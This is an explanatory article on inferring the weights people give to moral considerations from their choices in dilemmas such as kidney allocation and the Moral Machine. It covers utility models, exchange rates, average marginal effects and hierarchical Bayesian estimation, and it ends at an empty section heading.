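# Inferring the weights people give to moral considerations from their choices in dilemmas

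## Moral dilemmas as choice data

Moral preference elicitation is the practice of giving people moral dilemmas and inferring from their choices how much weight they give each consideration. A typical survey shows two patients who both need a kidney, or two groups of people in the path of a car, and asks whom to save. Respondents choose without giving reasons. From a few dozen such choices, a statistical model can find a set of weights, one per consideration, that would make those choices likely. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list studies that have done this for self-driving cars, kidneys, deliveries to food banks, life jackets and scarce medical care.

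### From a case to a score

One kidney is available for two patients. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and has no dependants. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two dependants.

People disagree about cases like this. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants to choose between two patients. One had 10 years to gain and one elderly dependant, while the other had 20 years to gain and no elderly dependants. The patients also differed in waiting time, body weight and the hours they could work afterwards. The answers split 53% to 47% in favour of the patient with the dependant.

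To analyse such a choice, a researcher first turns each patient into a row of numbers. Patient A becomes (20, 0) and patient B becomes (10, 2). Each number codes one property of the option, called a feature. The analysis leaves out any property that isn't coded, so a model with these two features cannot account for whether B's dependants are toddlers or nearly grown. A feature can also group different characters together. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used choices from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, and coded its characters using more general features. Sparing a female doctor, for instance, counts once under "female" and once under "doctor".

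A weight is the number by which the model multiplies a feature. Suppose that for some respondent a year of life has a weight of 0.1 and a dependant a weight of 0.4. Each patient's score is then the weighted sum of the features:

| | Years gained | Dependants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20 | 0 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.0 |
| Patient B | 10 | 2 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 |

For this respondent, one dependant makes up for four years of life. This ratio is called the exchange rate between the two features. Weights can also be negative. Some patients in the kidney surveys by Boerstler and colleagues had committed serious crimes, and a respondent who holds that against them gives past crimes a negative weight.

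Economists call an option's score its "utility", and a utility model is one that scores the options and makes the higher-scoring one more likely to be chosen. "Utility" here is only a name for the total score, and doesn't imply that the respondent is a utilitarian or holds any particular view about happiness.

### From a score to a probability

Patient A scores higher, but the model does not conclude that the respondent will pick A. It gives a probability, by the logistic choice rule, which statisticians also know as the Bradley–Terry rule:

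P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

When A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8, the difference is 0.2 and the probability of choosing A is 0.55. Raising the weight on a dependant to 0.8 increases B's score to 2.6 and lowers the probability of choosing A to 0.35. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 3-point lead for A gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

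The rule gives a probability partly because the researcher sees only some of what moves the respondent. In *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a textbook on models of this kind, Train splits the benefit a person gets from an action into a part the researcher observes and a part the researcher does not, and treats the unobserved part as random. If d is the difference in scores and ε is everything the features leave out, the respondent picks A whenever d + ε is greater than zero, that is, whenever ε is greater than −d. If ε follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the chance of that is 1 − 1/(1 + exp(d)), which simplifies to the rule above. The rule therefore depends on an assumed distribution for something nobody measured. The logistic distribution is attractive because it gives a formula that can be computed exactly, but Train warns that restrictions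 of this sort can make a model unrealistic.

The same person may also give different answers when comparing the same two things on different occasions. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory on this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his theory, each thing has a most common impression, and the impression on any given occasion may fall above or below it. A person's ranking of two things will therefore sometimes reverse if their most common impressions are close together, but almost never if they are far apart. On this account, a single answer is weak evidence of what a person generally thinks.

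A group's answers vary both because people disagree with each other and because individuals do not always give the same answer, and the group's percentages do not show how much each contributes. A 53–47 split could mean that everyone is torn, or that two camps are each quite sure. Asking the same people the question repeatedly helps to separate the two. In the kidney dilemma that split 53–47, Boerstler and colleagues found that participants gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time, far more often than if they had chosen at random, so most of the split came from disagreement between people.

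The formula can also give the same result for indifference and for strong conflicting concerns. Flanigan and Si contrast a person choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, who does not care about either, with a person choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers, who cares enormously about both. In a utility model, both choices can have a score difference near zero and a probability near one half. When Kim and colleagues fitted a utility model to the judgments of 1,727 American respondents, they found that people took longest over the dilemmas with probabilities near one half. The longer times are consistent with people struggling over close calls, though a crowded scene may simply take longer to read.

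The analyst infers weights by applying the rule in reverse, from choices to the weights that would make them likely. In the Bayesian version, the analyst starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible set of weights is before any answers come in. Each answer shifts plausibility towards the weights that made it more likely, and the updated plausibilities are called the posterior. If the weight on a dependant could only be 0.4 or 0.8, and both were equally plausible at the start, one choice of patient B would raise the plausibility of 0.8 from 0.50 to 0.59.

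Each answer changes the estimate only a little, so surveys ask for many. Boerstler and colleagues asked for sixty in a session, most of them about pairs of patients with random feature values. The randomness matters as much as the number of answers, because if patients with more years to gain always had fewer dependants, no number of answers could separate the weights of those two features.

### Where the method comes from

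Thurstone used pairwise comparisons to study moral opinion in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs from a list of 19 offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each, guessing if they had to. He then converted the percentages who chose each offence into distances on a scale of seriousness. If 90% of people call one crime worse than a second, and only 55% call the second worse than a third, the first two must be further apart on the scale than the last two. From the scale, Thurstone calculated that 83% of the students should rate seduction, then a crime, as worse than forgery. The actual figure was 82%. The predictions for other pairs had larger errors, occasionally of 8 or 9 points.

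Thurstone gave each offence its own position without breaking it down into features. Economists added features in what they call random-utility models. In a 2002 retrospective in Access Magazine, Daniel McFadden describes drawing on Thurstone and others to model how individual travellers choose between car, bus and train based on features such as cost and waiting time. Because it uses features, such a model can score an option that nobody has yet had the chance to choose. Before BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, opened, McFadden's team predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. A kidney model uses features in the same way to score pairs of patients who were not in the survey.

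The survey format comes mainly from conjoint analysis, in which respondents choose between or rate invented profiles that differ in several ways at once. Marketing researchers introduced it in the early 1970s, and sociologists developed a similar tool, the vignette study, in the same decade. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto illustrate its value with an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration, which changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so nobody could tell which of the three had influenced readers. Researchers can separate these effects by varying each attribute independently.

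Researchers built these models to study the choices of shoppers and commuters. *Models of Moral Decision Making* (Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff, 2021) says the field designed them for choices that are best given a consumer's preferences and budget, and neglected choices that are right given a person's moral preferences and the norms around them. Crockett's review *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* gives several reasons why moral psychologists took up the models, including that they can expose components of a decision that the decision alone does not show, and can connect moral psychology to neuroscience.

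Designers of algorithms had a more practical motive, since some of their systems already contained weights that somebody had to set. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm works out the swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, observe that committees set the priorities in these algorithms ad hoc and often opaquely, and propose estimating them from people's choices instead. Kim and colleagues add two advantages of utility models over deep learning, the training of large neural networks: they need far fewer answers, and a person can read their weights.

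Every method described so far is a fixed-feature model, meaning that the analyst chooses the list of features before estimating anything. Principle extraction, a newer alternative, does not require such a list. A language model reads the pairs and the choices and writes principles in ordinary language that would explain them. For the kidney cases, one might be "prefer the patient whom more people depend on". Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, did this for choices between pairs of texts, such as rival chatbot answers. They had a language model propose principles, merged the near-duplicates, and kept those that helped a language model reproduce the original choices. The output is a short list of sentences instead of the row of weights that a utility model would give.

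### Describing, predicting and prescribing

Researchers use inferred weights to describe how people judge, to predict their next judgment, and to decide what ought to be done. Evidence that supports one of these uses may give no support to another.

A utility model can predict a person's choices extremely well and still give a false description of how they think. For example, someone might always give the kidney to the patient with more dependants and look at years of life only to break a tie. This person doesn't add the two considerations together, but a model with a very large weight on dependants and a small one on years will reproduce practically every choice they make. People who reason somewhat like this are not rare. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty Americans about kidney allocation and found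 that ten applied thresholds to features or transformed them in other ways that a plain weighted sum does not capture.

Researchers usually test a model's predictions on choices they held back when fitting it. Kim and colleagues fitted their model to the first eight of each respondent's thirteen judgments and checked it against the other five. Good predictions are enough for many purposes, and it may not matter how respondents reach their judgments. But the weights can mislead when someone uses them for a question the test did not cover. McFadden admits in Access Magazine that the BART forecast was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". The total was right even though the model overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how much they would use the buses. A planner who used the same model to decide how much car and bus access the stations needed would have provided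 too little.

Prescribing differs from both more than they differ from each other. Thurstone said that the scale measured the seriousness of crimes "as judged", and that the students' judgments might be quite wrong by some other standard. The forecast for seduction and forgery was off by only one percentage point, but that accuracy gives a court no reason to punish seduction more heavily.

Most respondents favour the patient who drank less, but concluding that the exchange should do the same requires a further moral premise. According to Keswani and colleagues, designers commonly argue that the people a system affects should have a say in how it works. That premise is reasonable, but it makes the choice of respondents matter. Freedman and colleagues recruited theirs from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and partly for that reason they present their weights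 as a proof of concept. They write that doctors, policy-makers and the exchange's own patients and donors would have to take part in setting the weights before a real exchange adopted any.

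## What a weight measures

A weight multiplies its feature, so it equals the number of points an option gains when that feature alone goes up by one unit. Suppose a respondent, Ruth, has a weight of 0.30 on a dependant. Under the logistic choice rule, giving a patient one more dependant multiplies the odds that Ruth picks that patient by exp(0.30), or about 1.35. If the odds were even before, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.57.

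A weight isn't enough to show how strongly Ruth feels about dependants or how important they are to her decisions. A group's weight also isn't enough to show how many of its members think dependants should count.

### Exchange rates and scale

For Ruth, patient A (20 years to gain, no dependants) scores 2.0 and patient B (10 years, two dependants) scores 1.6, so she chooses A with a probability of 0.60. Her exchange rate is three years of life per dependant. If both of her weights double, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.69, but the exchange rate stays the same. The same holds for any other multiplier:

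| Weight per year | Weight per dependant | A's lead over B | Probability of choosing A | Years per dependant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 3 |

Statisticians call the overall size of the weights their scale. Someone with the weights in the top row chooses almost at random, and someone with the weights in the bottom row almost always picks A, but both would accept the same trades between years and dependants.

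The overall scale of a person's weights depends just as much on how consistently they answer as on how strongly they care. Suppose each consideration pulls on Ruth with some strength, and let D be the total pull towards A minus the total pull towards B. Each time she answers, random noise with a spread of s also pushes her one way or the other. The probability that she chooses A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−D/s)). Doubling D has the same effect as halving s, so we can't distinguish a person who cares twice as much about everything from one who cares the normal amount but answers with half the noise. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the two would choose A with the same probability in every possible dilemma.

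Showing people the same dilemma again doesn't help either, because how consistently they answer it also depends only on D/s, so another kind of evidence is needed. Kim and colleagues suggest response times, since a quick decision may mean that one option was worth much more to the person than the other. They left this for future work. A quick answer could also come from someone who has stopped paying attention.

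The noise includes everything the analyst leaves out, so the scale depends on the study as well as on the person. Suppose Ruth takes 2 points off a patient's score for a past crime, a random half of the patients have one, and the analyst ignores it. The crimes favour A in some cases and B in others, and averaged over all the cases, her probability of choosing A falls from 0.60 to 0.57. A model that leaves out crimes will fit this with weights about 30% smaller, even though Ruth's views and her exchange rate haven't changed.

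For these reasons, comparing raw weights across people or studies can be seriously misleading. Say another respondent, Omar, has a weight of 0.20 on a year of life and 0.40 on a dependant. His weight on dependants is higher than Ruth's, but he would give up only two years of life for a dependant, while she would give up three. Dependants therefore matter less to Omar in the sense most people would have in mind.

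The usual remedy is to normalise the weights, which means fixing their overall size by convention. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked participants what a policy for allocating hearts should achieve. They made each participant's weights sum to one, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the order of preference unchanged. Scaled this way, Ruth's weights become 0.25 and 0.75 and Omar's become 0.33 and 0.67, which shows the real difference between them. Another convention is to express the weights in units of one feature, so that a dependant is "worth three years" to Ruth. When that feature is money, economists call the result willingness to pay.

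Normalised weights are enough to rank options, but not to predict how often someone will choose each one. If the analyst put Ruth's normalised weights into the logistic rule, A would lead by 1.0 and the predicted probability of choosing A would be 0.73 instead of the correct 0.60. To make predictions, the analyst has to keep the scale as a separate number.

Exchange rates also need care when weights are averaged across people. Suppose a third respondent, Jonas, has a weight of 0.50 on both features, so that one dependant makes up for one year. The average of his exchange rate and Ruth's is two years per dependant. But their average weights are 0.30 for a year and 0.40 for a dependant, which gives a rate of 1.33. Jonas's larger weights pull this second figure towards his own rate, and they may be larger only because he answers more steadily. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning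 Preferences from Conjoint Data*, point out that the ratio of average weights is generally not the average of people's own ratios, so an analyst who wants exchange rates has to estimate both weights for the same person.

An average of these ratios can still be distorted by a single respondent who hardly cares about years of life. If that respondent's weight on a year is 0.001 and their weight on a dependant is 0.30, one dependant makes up for 300 years. Acharya and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Saha and Weeks, in which 1,191 people chose between invented political candidates. *Example*, a tutorial for the accompanying software, calculates how each respondent trades off a candidate being male against having run for office before. Even after the most extreme ratios are trimmed, the average is −1.7 with a 95% confidence interval from −3.3 to −0.1, which is too wide to be of much use.

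### Units, ranges and importance

Ruth's weight on a dependant is three times her weight on a year of life. That ratio depends on the unit used for life, so it doesn't show that dependants are three times as important to her. If the analyst measures life in months, her weight on a month is 0.0083, and her weight on a dependant is 36 times as large. If the analyst measures life in decades, her weight on a decade is 1.0, more than three times her weight on a dependant. All three versions give the same scores and predictions.

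Making the weights sum to one doesn't stop them from depending on the units. Length of life would get 25% of the total if measured in years, 3% if measured in months, and 77% if measured in decades. A reader who doesn't check the units can easily mistake these percentages for shares of importance.

It is more meaningful to compare how far each feature can move the score among the cases at hand. Suppose the patients in a survey have either 10 or 20 years to gain and zero, one or two dependants. Years can move Ruth's score by up to 1.0 and dependants by up to 0.6, so years matter more to her choices. If the patients in another survey have either 10 or 12 years to gain, years can move her score by only 0.2, and dependants matter three times as much as years, even though her weights are the same.

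Acharya and colleagues define importance in a way that takes the range into account. If the features vary independently, the variance of the score is the sum of the features' contributions, and a feature's importance is its share of that sum. For a feature like years, the contribution is the weight squared times the variance of the feature. In the survey with 10 or 20 years, years contribute 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and dependants contribute 0.09 × 0.67 = 0.06, so years have 81% of the importance. In the survey with 10 or 12 years, they have 14%.

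For the candidate experiment, the tutorial gives policy agenda 53% of the importance, talent 20%, gender 16%, number of children 9% and having run before 2%. These figures depend on the set of invented candidates as much as on the voters. The candidates wanted to keep the status quo, make moderate changes or carry out a complete overhaul. Voters gave moderate changes and a complete overhaul almost the same average weight, far above that of the status quo. If Saha and Weeks had left out the status quo candidates, the share for policy agenda would probably have been much lower.

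Whether people care more about years of life or about dependants depends on how many years and how many dependants. A hospital can use the weights to calculate how important each consideration is for its own patients, but it can't reuse the survey's importance figures.

### Average effects in the Moral Machine

Many studies of dilemma choices report average effects instead of estimating weights. An average effect is the change in how often people choose an option when one of its features changes, averaged over people and over the other features. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed this measure for conjoint studies in 2014 and called it the "average marginal component effect". It is attractive because a researcher who has randomised the features can calculate it without assuming a utility model.

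The best-known example is the Moral Machine website. Its main results are average effects, although Kim and colleagues fitted weights to some users' choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma has two groups of one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

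A session has thirteen dilemmas. One is completely random, and two are about each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In an age dilemma, the software pairs each character with an older one of the same sex, such as a boy with a man or an elderly man, and puts the younger characters on one side and the older ones on the other. In a number dilemma, both sides have the same characters, but one side also has up to four more. In all of these dilemmas, the software also varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so users almost never see the same one twice.

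This gives nine comparisons. The three strongest effects favour humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The other six, from strongest to weakest, favour people crossing legally over jaywalkers, higher over lower social status (in the main analysis, executives over homeless people), the fit over the large, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. The effect is 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course.

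In their supplement, Awad and colleagues treat each group in a dilemma as a separate observation, scored 1 if the user spared the group and 0 if not. The effect of age is the share of younger groups that users spared minus the share of older groups they spared. The researchers also made some adjustments to keep comparisons fair. For example, passengers can't jaywalk, so they compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without traffic signals.

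The effect of 0.49 for age is the difference between how often users spared the younger group and how often they spared the older one, not the share of people who favour the young. Users save one group or the other in each age dilemma, so the two shares add up to one. Users therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%. By the same arithmetic, an effect of 0.06 means that users kept the car on course 53% of the time.

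The size of the effect also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. Suppose they added an equal number of dilemmas with similar ages on both sides. Users would necessarily spare half of the young groups and half of the old ones in these dilemmas. The overall shares would become 62% and 38%, and the effect of age would drop to about 0.245, although nobody had changed their mind. Awad and colleagues had begun adding some dilemmas of this kind, but left them out of the main results because they would have roughly halved the effects for age, gender, fitness, status and species and made the nine comparisons unfair.

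If the utility model is right, a person's weights don't depend on the mix of cases in a survey, but the average effect of a consideration does, even when the weights are fixed. If two patients are otherwise level, one more dependant raises the probability that Ruth chooses the patient by 7 percentage points. If the other patient is already ahead by 3 points of utility, it raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points. A survey in which patients differ widely in life expectancy will therefore show a small average effect for dependants.

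Average effects don't give exchange rates either, because an effect can't go above 1, while a weight has no upper limit. With groups that differ only in age, a weight of 3 on being younger would produce an effect of 0.91 and a weight of 6 would produce 0.995, so the effects would be nearly equal even though one weight is twice the other. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study, warns that differences between its average effects are not rates of substitution, the economists' term for exchange rates. Acharya and colleagues show how to do the reverse and compute average effects from individual weights. They compare the results with directly calculated effects as a check, since a large gap may mean that the utility model is wrong.

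Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put each country's nine effects on a common scale and used an algorithm to group countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which also has a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and for the fit.

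Careless clicking pulls all nine effects towards zero, so differences in how carefully people answer could create differences between countries, but they can't explain why the Southern cluster is above the others on some comparisons and below them on another. The differences between countries also correlate with facts about those countries. For instance, users in countries with more economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally. A bigger worry is that the respondents selected themselves. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not take the results as the final word on what societies prefer. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-style format.

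### When most people oppose a feature with a positive effect

An average effect depends on both how many people favour a feature and how much it affects their choices. If most people weakly favour a feature and a minority strongly oppose it, the average effect can be negative.

Suppose patients differ in only two ways: whether they have a job, and whether they would live long after a transplant. The survey assigns both features at random for each patient. Suppose also that 40% of respondents always give the kidney to a patient with a job over one without. The other 60% give it to the patient who would live long, and consider jobs only if the two patients are equal on survival. They then favour the patient without a job, whom they see as worse off. When a respondent's rule leaves a tie, they choose each patient equally often.

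For the 40%, a patient with a job beats every rival without one and wins half of the contests against rivals who have one. Each kind of rival appears half of the time, so the patient wins 75% of contests. For the 60%, survival decides half of the contests, and the patient wins half of those. In the other half, the patient loses to every rival without a job and wins half of the contests against rivals who have one, so they win 37.5% of all contests.

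| | Chosen with a job | Chosen without a job | Effect of a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job first (40% of people) | 0.750 | 0.250 | +0.50 |
| Survival first (60% of people) | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.25 |
| Everyone | 0.525 | 0.475 | +0.05 |

The average effect of having a job is positive, even though 60% of people think that, other things being equal, the kidney should go to the patient without a job. If the survey always paired a patient who has a job with one who doesn't, as the Moral Machine does with young and old, every effect would double and the average would be +0.10. Its sign would still be the opposite of the majority's preference.

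Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik pointed out in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022) that an attribute can have a negative average effect even when most voters prefer it. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces an example from an earlier version of their work, with five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters care mainly about party and prefer the man within each party. The other two care mainly about gender and prefer women. A majority thus prefers a man to a woman of the same party, but the average effect of being a man is −1/15, because gender rarely changes how the first three vote and always decides how the other two do.

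According to Imai, defenders of the average effect, including the three researchers who introduced it, agree with the critics about what it is mathematically. They reply that it was meant to measure how much an attribute changes a candidate's share of the vote. This is a reasonable thing to want to know about elections, because real candidates differ in many ways at once, and a preference that only breaks ties will not move many votes. Imai concludes that the remaining disagreement is about which quantity suits a given question, and that this has to be judged case by case.

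For dilemmas, whether the average effect is the right measure depends on how someone wants to use it. A kidney exchange might ask how often the public would favour patients with jobs among the pairs of patients that actually come up. The average effect measures this if the survey's patients resemble the real ones. Imai warns researchers not to give every combination of attributes the same probability without a justification. The exchange might instead ask whether people want employment to count in a patient's favour at all. The average effect of +0.05 would suggest that they do, even though most of them want the reverse.

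Ganter (2021) criticizes the measure more strongly in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, arguing that it is unsuited to studying preferences because it mixes them with effects of how the researcher composed the profiles. Ganter adds that most researchers who study preferences use it anyway. The halving of the Moral Machine's age effect is a clear example of such a composition effect. Ganter proposes using the "average component preference" instead, which is designed to describe patterns of preference.

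In the Moral Machine's results, someone who always spares the younger group has a personal effect of 1, the highest possible. The average is 0.49, so people who lean towards the young must have made at least 49% of the decisions. The other decisions could in theory all come from people who lean very slightly towards the old, but that would be a peculiar population, and it's much more likely that a clear majority favours the young. The average effect for staying on course is only 0.06, so people who lean that way may have made as few as 6% of the decisions, and the result doesn't show what most people want.

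Awad and colleagues used questionnaires from nearly half a million users to compare groups by age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. None of the nine effects changed direction between groups. Both men and women, for instance, spared female characters more often than male ones. So the overall results don't hide opposite averages for, say, religious and non-religious users. But because each group's result is also an average, most of its members could still lean the other way, just as most users could overall.

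The distinction matters when governments use the results. A German ethics commission decided in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that officials who follow this rule will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. The strength of that backlash would depend on how many people want cars to favour children and how much they mind when cars don't, and we can't get both numbers from one average.

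The candidate experiment shows that an average weight can conceal large differences between people. The average weight on a candidate's being male is −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so respondents could easily seem indifferent to gender. But the tutorial estimates that 54% of them lean towards women and 46% towards men. The average weight is −0.27 among Democrats and +0.23 among Republicans. Gender can therefore account for 16% of the importance while having almost no average effect. In another experiment that Acharya and colleagues reanalyse, on candidates who violate democratic norms, practically all voters oppose the violations, but they differ in how strongly, and many care more about party and policy.

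To separate direction from intensity, a researcher needs an estimate for each person. *Estimating and using individual marginal component effects from conjoint experiments* proposes calculating average effects separately for each respondent, with some changes to the survey design. Acharya and colleagues instead use a neural network to predict each respondent's weights from characteristics such as party, age and education. Both approaches need a lot of data. In the candidate experiment each person made only three choices. According to the software's diagnostic, that is enough to estimate averages but not how much weights vary across people, so the 54% is a rough figure.

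## Estimating the weights of individuals and groups together

Most surveys of dilemmas collect too few answers per person to estimate anyone's weights from their own answers alone. Suppose only two of the thirteen dilemmas in a Moral Machine session involve age, and a respondent spares the younger group both times. A larger weight on youth always makes those two answers more likely, so the best-fitting weight is infinite.

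The analyst could instead pool the answers and fit one set of weights to everybody. Pooled estimates are much steadier, but they treat two people who disagree as if they were one person answering inconsistently.

A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise between estimating each person's weights separately and estimating one set of weights for the whole group. It estimates each person's weights together with the distribution of weights in their group, so other people's answers help estimate the weights that a person's own answers leave uncertain. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the standard version in consumer research, in which each shopper has their own weights, and these follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread the analyst estimates from all the shoppers at once. Kim and colleagues applied the same structure to the Moral Machine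 in 2018.

### The model step by step

Kim and colleagues describe each side of a dilemma with a list of 24 numbers. Twenty count characters, such as old men or female doctors, and four describe the situation, such as how many people are crossing on a red light. A matrix of zeros and ones, with 18 rows and 24 columns, converts the list into 18 more general features. For example, the matrix has a one in the row for "old" and the column for "old man", so each old man adds one to "old". If two old men and an old woman are crossing on red, the list has a 2 for "old man", a 1 for "old woman" and a 3 for "red light", and the matrix converts these into 3 for "old", 1 for "female" and 3 for "red light".

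Each respondent has 18 weights, one per feature. The utility model from the kidney examples uses these weights to score the two outcomes by who survives and gives the probability that the respondent makes the car swerve.

The next step connects the respondents to each other:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is respondent i's list of weights, and w_g is the average list for group g, which Kim and colleagues call the "group norm". Σ_g is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, which is large when members of the group disagree about that feature. The other entries show how pairs of weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too, but the matrix describes variation within one group, where people who care more than average about infants probably also care more than average about pregnant women.

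The group's mean and covariance are also unknown, so they need priors. Kim and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero for the mean and the LKJ (Lewandowski-Kurowicka-Joe) distribution, with shape parameter η = 2, for the covariance matrix. But LKJ is a distribution over correlation matrices, which always have ones on the diagonal. Read literally, their formula would fix the variance of every weight at 1, leaving no way to estimate how much people disagree about each weight. *Multivariate priors for hierarchical models*, part of the manual for the Bayesian programming language Stan, recommends splitting the covariance matrix into the correlations, which get the LKJ prior, and the spread of each weight, which gets a separate prior.

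The LKJ prior gives a correlation matrix Ω a density proportional to det(Ω)^(η−1), which favours weak correlations when η is above 1, and does so more strongly as the number of weights grows. With 18 weights and η = 2, the correlation between any two of them has a 95% prior probability of being between −0.42 and 0.42. If concern for infants and concern for pregnant women really have a correlation of 0.8, many answers will be needed to show it.

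Finally, Bayes' rule combines everything:

P(w, w_g, Σ_g | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | w_g, Σ_g) × P(w_g) × P(Σ_g)

The first factor on the right is high when the individual weights make the observed choices likely. The second is high when those weights are typical of the group, and the last two are the priors for the group. The result is a joint posterior, which is one distribution over all the unknowns. The analyst needs this because the estimates of the group's mean and of each member's weights depend on each other.

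Kim and colleagues illustrated the model by fitting it to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark. They had to estimate 1,782 individual weights, 18 group means, 18 variances and 153 correlations, about 700 more unknowns than answers. Without the assumption that Danes resemble each other, the problem would have no definite solution. The paper shows the inferred norm for the group and the visibly different profiles of three Danes.

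### How strongly the group pulls

Suppose the average weight on some feature in a group is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Mette belongs to the group, and her own answers suggest a weight of 2.0, with a standard error of 1.0. Eight dilemmas that depended only on this feature would give roughly that precision.

If we treat the group's mean and spread as known, the best estimate for Mette is an average of the two figures, each multiplied by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its uncertainty. The group's precision is 1/0.5² = 4 and that of Mette's answers is 1/1.0² = 1:

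(4 × 0.8 + 1 × 2.0) / (4 + 1) = 1.04

Statisticians call this pull towards the group mean shrinkage. The posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.45, so Mette's weight could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.9. If she kept answering in the same way, the estimate would move towards 2.0, but slowly, since it takes four times as many answers to halve the standard error:

| Mette's answers | Standard error | Share of the estimate from the group mean | Estimate |
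|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 | 80% | 1.04 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 20% | 1.76 |

The group's spread matters as much as its mean. With a spread of 1.0 instead of 0.5, Mette's eight answers would give an estimate of 1.40. The missing prior for the variances is therefore important, because the variances determine how much each person's estimate relies on their own answers rather than on the group's mean.

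The covariance matrix lets the same eight answers change Mette's other weights. Suppose the eight dilemmas were about infants, and that the weights on infants and pregnant women have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. Her answers raised her weight on infants to 0.24 above the group's average, so the model raises her weight on pregnant women by half of that, 0.12, although she has never seen a dilemma involving a pregnant woman. This is a sensible guess if the correlation is right, but it is still a guess based on other people.

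### What the tests isolate

To test the model, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 random Moral Machine users who had completed at least one session, and drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from them. They used each person's first eight judgments to predict the other five, both with the full model and with three simpler ones:

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everyone |
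| Benchmark 2 | 18 features | One set for everyone |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 features | A set for each person, fitted separately |
| Full model | 18 features | A set for each person, around a group mean |

The first two benchmarks differ only in how they code the dilemmas, so the gap between them shows what the more general features contribute. Comparing the full model with Benchmark 2 is meant to show the value of letting people differ, and comparing it with Benchmark 3 is meant to show the value of learning about one person from others. As expected, Benchmark 3 did not improve as the sample grew, because it doesn't use data from new respondents to learn about existing ones. The full model kept improving and outperformed all three benchmarks.

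The last two gaps are harder to attribute to a single cause than the first, because only the full model has the covariance matrix. A hierarchical model without correlations would have separated the benefit of the group mean from that of the correlations, but Kim and colleagues did not include one.

Kim and colleagues found that 1,727 American respondents answered more slowly when a dilemma was close. This is some independent support for the model's scores, since the model had not used response times, but it isn't evidence for the hierarchical part. A model with one set of weights for everyone would probably also score many of the same dilemmas as close, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. In Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, response times are one of three routes to fast inference, along with general features and the link between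 individual and society.

### Eight answers and eighteen weights

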